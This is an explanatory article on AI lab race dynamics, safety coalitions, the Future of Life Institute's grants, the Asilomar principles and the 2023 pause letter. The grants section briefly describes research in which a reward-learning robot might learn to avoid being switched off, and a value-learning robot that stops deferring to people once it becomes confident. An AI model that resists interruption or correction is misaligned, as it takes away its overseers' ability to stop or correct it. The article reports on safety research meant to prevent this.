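# Industry and academic coalitions for AI safety and their effect on cooperation between labs

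## Why competing AI developers find it hard to cooperate on safety

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call these companies labs. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from their models, whether from accidents, misuse or a model that escapes its developers' control. Since 2015, foundations, universities and labs have formed coalitions for this work, which are lasting arrangements in which separate organisations pool money, share information or make joint promises. Some coalitions pay for research. In others, labs warn each other of threats, test each other's models or make public pledges. In 2026, several heads of labs spoke in favour of slowing down together.

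AI labs find it hard to cooperate on safety because they compete for customers and staff. A lab that spends three extra months testing a model may lose both to one that doesn't. The resulting pressure on every lab to spend less time on safety is called race dynamics, and lab leaders talk about it openly. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

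### Two labs and a table of payoffs

Social scientists call this kind of situation a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines it as one in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each party believes it is in its own interest to defect. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. In AI, one lab might cut back its safety work to move faster and get ahead of its rivals, which then cut back theirs to keep up. The labs would end up roughly where they started relative to each other, but with riskier systems.

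This table uses invented numbers to make the logic easier to check. Each of two labs can either be careful or rush. Each cell lists Lab A's payoff first, then Lab B's.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to rush. If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A gets one more point by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because A would gain by rushing even if it were certain that B would be careful.

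Now suppose that a rushed model can cause an accident that hurts both labs, no matter which one built it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses such a case, an AI counterpart to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that would damage the whole industry's reputation. If the accident lowers each lab's payoff by 2 points on average, both payoffs fall by 2 in every cell where either lab rushes.

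| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does best by matching B's choice. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing, and if B rushes, A gets −1 by rushing and −2 by being careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is stable for both labs to be careful and also for both to rush, because in either case neither lab gains by changing course alone.

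Which of the two outcomes the labs reach depends on how much they trust each other. If A assigns probability *p* to B being careful, A can expect 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points from being careful and 2*p* − (1 − *p*) from rushing, so it should be careful if *p* is above one half. More generally, if the shared loss is *L* points, *p* must exceed 1/*L*. The threshold falls to one quarter when the loss is 4 points, and no amount of trust is enough when the loss is 1 point or less.

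Even with the payoffs in the original table, labs can have reason to cooperate if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each lab responds to a rival's rush by rushing in every later round. A lab that rushes first gains 1 point now but loses 2 in each later round, so being careful is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one in three. This works only if labs can see each other rush and have time to respond. Askell and her co-authors warn that very fast AI progress would make development more like a game played once.

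The table that best describes real labs probably depends on what they are deciding. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The size of the danger also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at its own rate. When the risk of a shared disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium in this model among strategies that depend only on the current progress of the two firms and safety research. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint can be equilibria, and at high risk, racing no longer is. Labs that disagree about the risk may therefore disagree about which game they are in.

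There is also some early experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always choose the unsafe option earn more per round than two who always choose the safe one, but risk losing everything at the end. Two always-safe players can expect 59 points each, and two always-unsafe players can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss, so safety gives the higher expected score once the risk of loss exceeds about 13 percent. The main finding is that players who fall behind turn to unsafe choices. It came from exploratory analysis, which makes it weaker evidence than a result the researchers had committed to testing in advance.

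Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their caution depend on what they expect from other labs. A safety framework is a lab's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and Anthropic's originally included a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and justified the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as seeing little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI added a related condition to its own framework in 2025. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust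 its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it confirms the change in risk, announces the adjustment and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. That clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The companies' explanations don't prove that competition caused these changes, since a company has obvious reasons to blame its rivals for a weaker promise.

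### A model of the race

The payoff tables assume a reward for rushing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives that reward from features of the race. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

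A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and a higher µ means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if µ is 0.5 and very little if µ is 20.

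Suppose first that two teams (*n* = 2) have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each wins half the time. If a team lowers its caution *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of the rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = µ/(*en*), which here is 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

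If each team knows its own capability *x* and nothing about its rival's, it chooses a caution of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or *x*/2 in the example. Weak teams take fewer precautions to make up for their weakness, so when both teams are weak, the winner is a reckless one. The risk of disaster in the example is 33 percent.

If everyone knows everything, the stronger team can afford only as much caution as its lead allows, namely the lead divided by *e*. With any more, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a caution of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster, and averaging over all possible leads gives 42 percent. Working through the same formulas for other cases, with µ still at 2, gives these risks of disaster:

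| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk and more teams raise it, at least for these values. However, extra teams make the race safer when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability, because a weak team is then unlikely to win. Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and it can be most dangerous when they know exactly how close a rival is. But when enmity is low and skill matters little relative to corner-cutting (a low µ), knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own.

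The information in this model concerns who is ahead, not the security flaws, test methods and accidents that labs would mostly want to share for safety's sake. The result is therefore weaker evidence against coalitions that share information than it may seem. The teams also choose their level of caution once and can't watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can stop for good and others eventually notice, Fudenberg and Koh find close to the opposite. If news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, racing forever can sustain itself, though faster news can backfire for a while because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is also harder to sustain when firms keep capabilities hidden until release. It seems plausible, then, that evidence of whether a rival is keeping a promise helps, while a live reading of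 its progress might not. Armstrong and his co-authors also note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five factors that raise a lab's incentive to cooperate, and each corresponds to something in the payoff tables:

- *High trust*: the lab thinks it likely that others will cooperate (a higher *p*).
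- *Shared upside*: it expects a lot from everyone being careful (the 3 in the first table).
- *Low exposure*: it loses little if it is careful and others are not (the 0).
- *Low advantage*: it gains little by rushing while others are careful (the 4).
- *Shared downside*: it expects a bad result if everyone rushes (the 1).

The factors interact. A lab with a rival close behind has more to lose by being careful alone, and more reason to doubt that the rival will be careful, because the rival gains more by rushing. To shift these factors in favor of cooperation, the three authors recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, doing joint research, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high safety standards. They don't ask labs to stop competing on products. Antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, would stand in the way of that.

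Their argument assumes that being first is worth a good deal. They acknowledge this as a weakness, since in many industries late entrants do better by learning from the pioneer's mistakes. They also argue that drug companies, which care about speed too, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. By that reasoning, a coalition of AI labs is trying to do by agreement what other industries do largely under outside pressure.

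### What labs can exchange, and how to tell whether it mattered

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists many ways labs could cooperate, from joint testing to a shared pause. Some would require a lab to give up far more than others.

Funding outside researchers is the easiest form of cooperation, since a lab gives up no secrets and no lead. Labs also have a good reason to fund this work jointly. Trout points out that safety research benefits competitors too, so each company tends to spend too little on its own. Sharing information is harder. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to tell each other about threats, flaws and accidents, but a warning may embarrass the sender or reveal something about its products. Cross-testing, in which one lab lets a rival run safety tests on its model, is harder still, because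 the rival may find faults that the developer would rather keep quiet. Binding rules take away a lab's freedom to change its mind when market conditions change.

Slowing development demands the largest sacrifice from a lab, because the lab gives up its lead. It may also bring the largest gains in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in a period when AI increasingly automates AI research. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers that chance to about 54 percent, while a common limit on capability research extends the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly and much of the benefit is lost. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are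 not forecasts, because the 75 percent is an assumption that Gan takes from a published scenario and the results change a lot with the inputs.

For any of these exchanges, the thing to look for is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the coalition. A list of funded papers or signed pledges doesn't establish one. Different exchanges call for different evidence:

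| What labs exchange | Evidence of a counterfactual effect | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money for outsiders | Funded researchers do safety work that similar applicants without a grant do not | The researchers would have found other money |
| Information | A lab fixes a flaw after a rival's warning, before its own staff had noticed it | The flaw was already public |
| Access to models | A rival's test exposes a fault that the developer had missed, and the developer changes the model or delays its release | The developer publishes the fault and changes nothing |
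| Binding rules | A lab keeps a rule when breaking it would pay, and comparable labs outside the agreement behave differently | A law already required the same conduct |
| Slower development | A lab holds back a model it could have released, against a schedule that predates the agreement | Technical trouble or a shortage of chips caused the delay |

The labs that join a coalition are often the ones that already cared about safety, so comparing members with non-members tends to overstate the coalition's effect. Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable too, because laws, public opinion and the models themselves change over the same months. A coalition can also improve safety without making rivals cooperate, as when a company pays a university to study a problem and its competitors read the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have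 voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but it found only limited evidence on how well such measures work over time.

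## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research grants

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. The money came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy, this was the first formal grant competition in AI safety. No AI lab contributed money, but several lab leaders helped plan the conference that led to the grants.

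### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee that included DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The other members were academics, among them Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Participants discussed the economics of AI, the law on autonomous machines, how and when people might build human-level AI, and whether such a system could then rapidly improve itself. Hassabis and Musk gave talks.

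The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. They didn't make the meeting public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a forum post from the time. The privacy may have helped competitors speak frankly. It also means outsiders can't check whether the lab leaders told each other anything they wouldn't have said in public.

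An open letter followed within days. According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Russell wrote the first draft with Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford. More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The letter had over 8,600 signatures by the end of the year. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include DeepMind's founders, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Yann LeCun, and researchers at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

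The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the goal as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They made no promises about how their companies would test or release AI, so an executive could sign without revealing a secret or delaying a product.

A longer document with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave examples of the research they had in mind. The institute's later call for proposals grouped the technical questions under four headings. For a delivery robot that must never drive faster than 6 kilometres an hour, they might look like this:

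- *Verification*: can engineers prove that the robot always obeys the limit?
- *Validity*: could it obey the limit and still do harm, for example by blocking an ambulance?
- *Security*: could an outsider manipulate it?
- *Control*: can people stop or correct it once it is running?

### From nearly 300 applications to 37 grants

Soon after the conference, Musk pledged $10 million for this kind of research. He gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The pledge was about five times the combined annual budget of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two of the few organisations already working on the problem. Each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

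The institute planned to award about $6 million of this in a first round, under the rules set out in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Only universities and other non-profits could apply. Their research had to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, and the institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more advanced. It also wanted to pay for projects that companies and the usual government funders, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would probably turn down. Short proposals were due by 1 March, and applicants who passed the first review had until 17 May to submit a full one.

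Nearly 300 teams applied for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants. The grants covered about a fifteenth of the money requested. Thirty-two were for research projects, with a median of about $130,000, and four paid for conferences and education. The remaining grant, the largest at $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI policy.

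The institute has published several totals for the programme, which cover different things:

| Total | What it most likely covers |
|---|---|
| $11 million | Everything the two donors pledged: $10 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| About $7 million, or $7.1 million | What the institute planned to award in the 2015 round |
| $6.7 million | The sum of the 37 recommended amounts |
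| $6.5 million | The total now on the institute's website |

The largest figure comes from the headline of the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. According to the article's text, the 37 teams would get about $7 million, and the institute was holding back the remaining $4 million for the areas that proved most promising. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, also reported a figure of about $7 million, to be spent over three years.

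The differences between the lower figures are harder to explain. The institute paid in yearly instalments and continued a project only if it was going well, so it may have spent less than planned. Judging by its accounts, it had paid out about $4.8 million by the end of 2016. A fair summary of the 2015 round's size is $6.5 to $7 million.

### What some of the grants paid for

Three of the winning projects were about value learning, in which an AI system works out what people want by observing them. If programmers instead write down the goal themselves, they may leave out something important.

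Russell received $342,727, the largest of the 32 project grants. The best-known result is a 2016 paper that he wrote with three Berkeley colleagues on what they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's goal by watching what the person does. Russell's group turned this into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both score points according to the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn the goal and the human a reason to teach it.

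Suppose a robot can make tea or coffee and assigns equal probability to its owner wanting either. The right drink earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and asking loses 1 point because it takes up the owner's time. Guessing earns 5 points on average, while asking first earns 9. Guessing becomes the better choice once the robot is more than 90 percent sure of the answer. The robot defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, so it stops deferring when it becomes confident, which is a problem if its confidence is misplaced.

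Owain Evans, then at Oxford, received $227,212 to work on a weakness in value learning. The usual algorithms assume that people always act in their own best interest. If someone puts off a tax return every evening and ends up paying a fine, such an algorithm would infer that he prefers the fine to the paperwork. Evans and his co-authors built models that also allow for false beliefs and for preferences that change over time, so the algorithm can instead infer that he wanted to file the return but kept giving in to the temptation to delay.

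Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study what he called counterfactual human oversight. Having a person approve every decision a system makes is slow and expensive, but without oversight the system may pursue the wrong goal. Christiano proposed a system that does what its operator would have told it to do if involved. He noted that the system might predict the operator's instructions wrongly, and that the operator might not be able to judge decisions in very complex areas without help. Researchers now call the second problem scalable oversight, and it has become more pressing as AI systems have improved.

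All three stayed in the field. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Christiano joined OpenAI and later started a non-profit, and Evans now leads Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. The grants may not have made much difference to their careers, since all three had attended the Puerto Rico conference and were interested in the subject before they applied.

Bostrom's grant led to a paper by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind about AI systems that learn from rewards and that a person sometimes has to interrupt. If interruptions reduce a robot's reward, it may learn to avoid the person with the off switch. Armstrong and Orseau described a way to make the system disregard interruptions when it learns, so that it has no incentive to prevent them. The Future of Life Institute argued in its *2016 Annual Report* that DeepMind's involvement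 had helped to bring such concerns into the mainstream.

### What Open Philanthropy's money added

Open Philanthropy contributed because it expected the competition to attract more good proposals than it could fund. Musk had capped his share of the round at $6 million, and the institute had to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made short projects hard to fit in. If the institute spent $500,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects and $1.5 million on three-year ones, the three-year projects would use $1.5 million in each later year, leaving $500,000 unspent each time. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 did not have this restriction. The foundation also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over more years.

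The foundation also took part in choosing the winners. Dario Amodei, who was then one of its scientific advisers and now heads Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that the foundation believed would otherwise have dropped out after the first round. Ten of them advanced and four received grants. The foundation's grant increased the number of projects funded, and Amodei's influence mainly affected which ones were chosen.

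Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the projects after they had been running for about a year and a half. The foundation estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off for funding before it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The estimate of eight seems about right, since the foundation's contribution of $1,186,000 divided by eight is about $148,000, close to the average project grant.

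However, probably not all eight projects depended on the extra money. Without it, the institute might have saved some of them by making other grants smaller. Open Philanthropy also said in 2015 that some of the funded projects would probably have found money elsewhere.

The foundation's staff also gave their impressions of the competition as a whole, with low confidence because they hadn't studied the projects in depth:

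| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 on policy and strategy | At least some might well have happened anyway |
| 8 led by people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
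| 2 on training in reasoning skills | Likely to be valuable |

Open Philanthropy described only nine projects as both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. It relied on its own impressions and on what the grantees reported. Following the applicants who narrowly missed a grant, to see how many did the research anyway, would provide better evidence. The reviewers also weren't independent. Dewey had helped to run the competition before the foundation hired him, and his colleague Howie Lempel had handled the grant. Lempel thought the foundation's involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

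The reviewers were surprised that many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would expect a single graduate student to cost. AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop, received a small grant of $49,310. Together with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, this was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

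Budgets were low partly because the institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this drove some strong applicants away. Several good proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the two rounds, although Open Philanthropy never learned why. It thought these withdrawals might help explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used in today's leading AI models. If so, the competition lost some of the research that would have been most useful to the labs.

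### Papers, workshops and government programmes

By the end of 2016 the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from its grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or attended. Both numbers make the programme look slightly more productive than it was. The grants paid for only 15 of the workshops, and grantees attended most of the others only as participants. The institute's list of publications includes a working paper and a technical report, which are not normally peer reviewed.

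A count of papers is also a poor measure of how much new safety research the money bought. After following the projects for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers who relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. It didn't name any projects, and readers can't tell from the publications alone which work was relabelled. For instance, one grant supported a paper on hash functions for statistical inference. The institute presents it as progress towards AI systems whose accuracy engineers can guarantee, which would be useful for safety, but a computer scientist with no interest in AI safety could easily have written the same paper.

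The grants may have done more for the field's reputation than for any particular line of research. Before 2015, many AI researchers regarded talk of dangerous AI as science fiction, and a competition with expert reviewers gave academics a respectable way to work on it. In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference, but that nearly everyone there had signed the letter by the end. This is the institute's own account, and people who accept an invitation to such a conference are more likely than others to sign. Open Philanthropy thought the competition had probably made safety research seem more legitimate and prompted researchers in nearby fields to consider it, but couldn't tell how large these benefits were.

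Two US government agencies also took up related topics. In the better documented case, the NSF invited proposals for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Russell had argued for wording similar to the institute's, and Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted him partly because of the open letter. The letter therefore probably had some influence on a government funder. There is no comparable evidence for the grants, because Open Philanthropy didn't know whether they had anything to do with the official contacting Russell.

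The second case is DARPA's programme on explainable AI, which aims to produce systems whose decisions people can understand. Open Philanthropy thought publicity about the grants might have contributed to the programme, but had no specific information to support this. DARPA had its own reasons to fund the work, since explainability is useful to anyone who wants to rely on AI, including soldiers.

### Little sign of an effect on cooperation between labs

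The grants did not require labs to cooperate with each other. Philanthropists provided the money, and universities and non-profits spent it. The only joint act by rival companies was the letter, which was also published in *AI Magazine*. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), as the published letter is titled, lists ten names, including Horvitz of Microsoft, the three founders of DeepMind and the two founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up.

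The letter could still have made later cooperation a little easier where it depends on trust, as in a stag hunt, because a public signature is some evidence that a rival's leaders take safety seriously. The evidence is weak, however, because a leader who intended to rush could have signed as easily as one who intended to be careful.

There were also few labs to bring together. Of the three companies that now dominate discussions of AI safety, only DeepMind existed in January 2015, and it belonged to Google. OpenAI began that December. Its founders included Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher, who had both been in Puerto Rico and signed the letter. Their shared concern about safety didn't stop them from starting a competitor to DeepMind. In most of the cases worked through earlier using Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team makes a race more dangerous.

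If the programme had much influence on the labs, it probably came through the people who took part. Open Philanthropy thought taking part might have strengthened Amodei's engagement with AI safety, but it wasn't confident. He went on to work at OpenAI and then to co-found Anthropic. In 2017, while he and Christiano were at OpenAI, they published research with Legg and others at DeepMind on training AI systems from people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. This was cooperation between rival labs, and in 2015 Amodei had been a reviewer, Christiano a grantee and Legg an organiser of the conference. But they worked on the same problems in a very small field, and could easily have found each other without the institute's help.

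## How the Future of Life Institute moved from convening the labs to criticising them

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought lab leaders and academics together at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) describes the meeting as a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. Within nine years the institute was calling for a ban on the technology that several labs were trying to build, and giving those labs mostly poor grades for safety.

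### The Asilomar Principles

The main result of the conference was a list of 23 principles for AI research and policy. Small groups discussed a draft, and the organisers then surveyed everyone present on each version of each principle. They kept the ones that at least 90 percent of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is about race dynamics: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." This went further than the 2015 letter, which asked for more research but did not address relations between companies. Leaders of two competing labs publicly endorsed cooperation on safety by signing the principles: Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk of OpenAI, where Sutskever was then research director and Musk co-chaired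 the board. The principles eventually gathered 5,720 signatures.

However, nobody could have checked whether a lab kept to the fifth principle. It doesn't say what counts as corner-cutting, so a company that shortened its safety tests from three months to three weeks could still claim to comply. The 90 percent rule may partly explain the vagueness, since wording that nearly everyone at such a meeting can accept is unlikely to constrain any company much. The institute was open about the incentives to race. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, published on the institute's website, Conn (2017) wrote that the first teams to develop a technology win money, prestige and market power.

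Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the principles should have required openness about what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. Without it, he argued, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and interpret them reasonably. Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, also called for closer scrutiny because many signatories were wealthy and powerful.

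In July 2023 a committee of the California Assembly considered a resolution to state the legislature's support for the principles, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The resolution repeats the principle on races word for word, but it would put no duty on labs and shows only that the wording had spread.

### Grants and fellowships after 2015

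The Future of Life Institute also continued to fund research. Its *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* supported ten projects on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Two dealt directly with cooperation between developers. One used evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, to study what would make racing developers follow safety rules. The researchers planned to compare rewards with punishments, and pressure from other developers with pressure from an institution. The other covered AI governance more broadly, including how parties to an AI agreement could verify that everyone was keeping it.

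Another of the ten projects took up an idea from Paul Christiano, one of the 2015 grantees, for supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisor. A person splits a hard question into parts and gives each part to a copy of an existing AI system. Engineers then train a new system to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of that system for the next round. Together, the person and the copies are slow, but they should always be more capable than the system they are supervising. AI in 2018 wasn't good enough to test this properly, so the researchers planned to have people stand in for the AI and see whether difficult reasoning could be broken into small, mostly independent pieces.

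In 2021 the Future of Life Institute announced a much larger programme of $25 million. The money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and supporters of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. The programme covered every kind of existential risk, which the institute defined as events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. It strongly emphasised collaboration, but mostly between countries and hardly at all between companies. The donors were also from outside the AI industry, whereas the main donor in 2015 went on to co-found OpenAI.

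Part of the gift paid for fellowships. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, a doctoral fellow receives five years of tuition and fees, $10,000 for research expenses and, in the United States, Britain and Canada, $40,000 a year to live on. The institute lists 17 fellows, eight of them from the first class in 2022. Three of those eight worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of training AI from human feedback, the technique that Christiano, Dario Amodei and researchers at DeepMind developed together in 2017.

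More recent grants have had less to do with technical research. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* highlights eight, including support for a journalism project, a faith-based initiative in Utah, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project and a media company that makes films and television. The list leaves out many grants that the institute awarded through separate competitions, but none of the ten projects in the 2018 round was a public campaign.

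### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. Under the pause, labs could have kept selling their existing models and doing most other research. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

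In the case for the letter, the labs' situation resembled a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. The institute believed that the labs "would like a pause" but felt pressure from competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If the labs were instead in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the others do, a public promise would not be enough without some way to catch and punish cheating.

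The institute also cited the precedent of research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s biologists halted some of these experiments until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 had agreed on safety rules. The comparison is limited because the experiments took place mainly in academic laboratories, where biologists could wait a year without losing customers to competitors.

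More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter a week later, and the total has since reached 31,810. Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, signed. Three DeepMind researchers also signed, according to The Decoder. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not sign. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added false names.

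No lab paused. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". But in March the institute had called a pause by the companies its "central hope". Musk announced his own lab, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out.

Two months after the pause letter, the heads of the same three labs (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis) signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about the danger of human extinction from AI. The statement did not ask for a pause. All three were evidently willing to say that AI could be catastrophic, so disbelief in the risk can't fully explain why they didn't sign the earlier letter.

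The Future of Life Institute claimed a different kind of success in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), writing that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It noted that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. The letter may well have helped, given how much press coverage it received. But ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter and GPT-4 the week before, and legislators would surely have taken an interest in both anyway. Negotiations on the European law had been under way since 2021.

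### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

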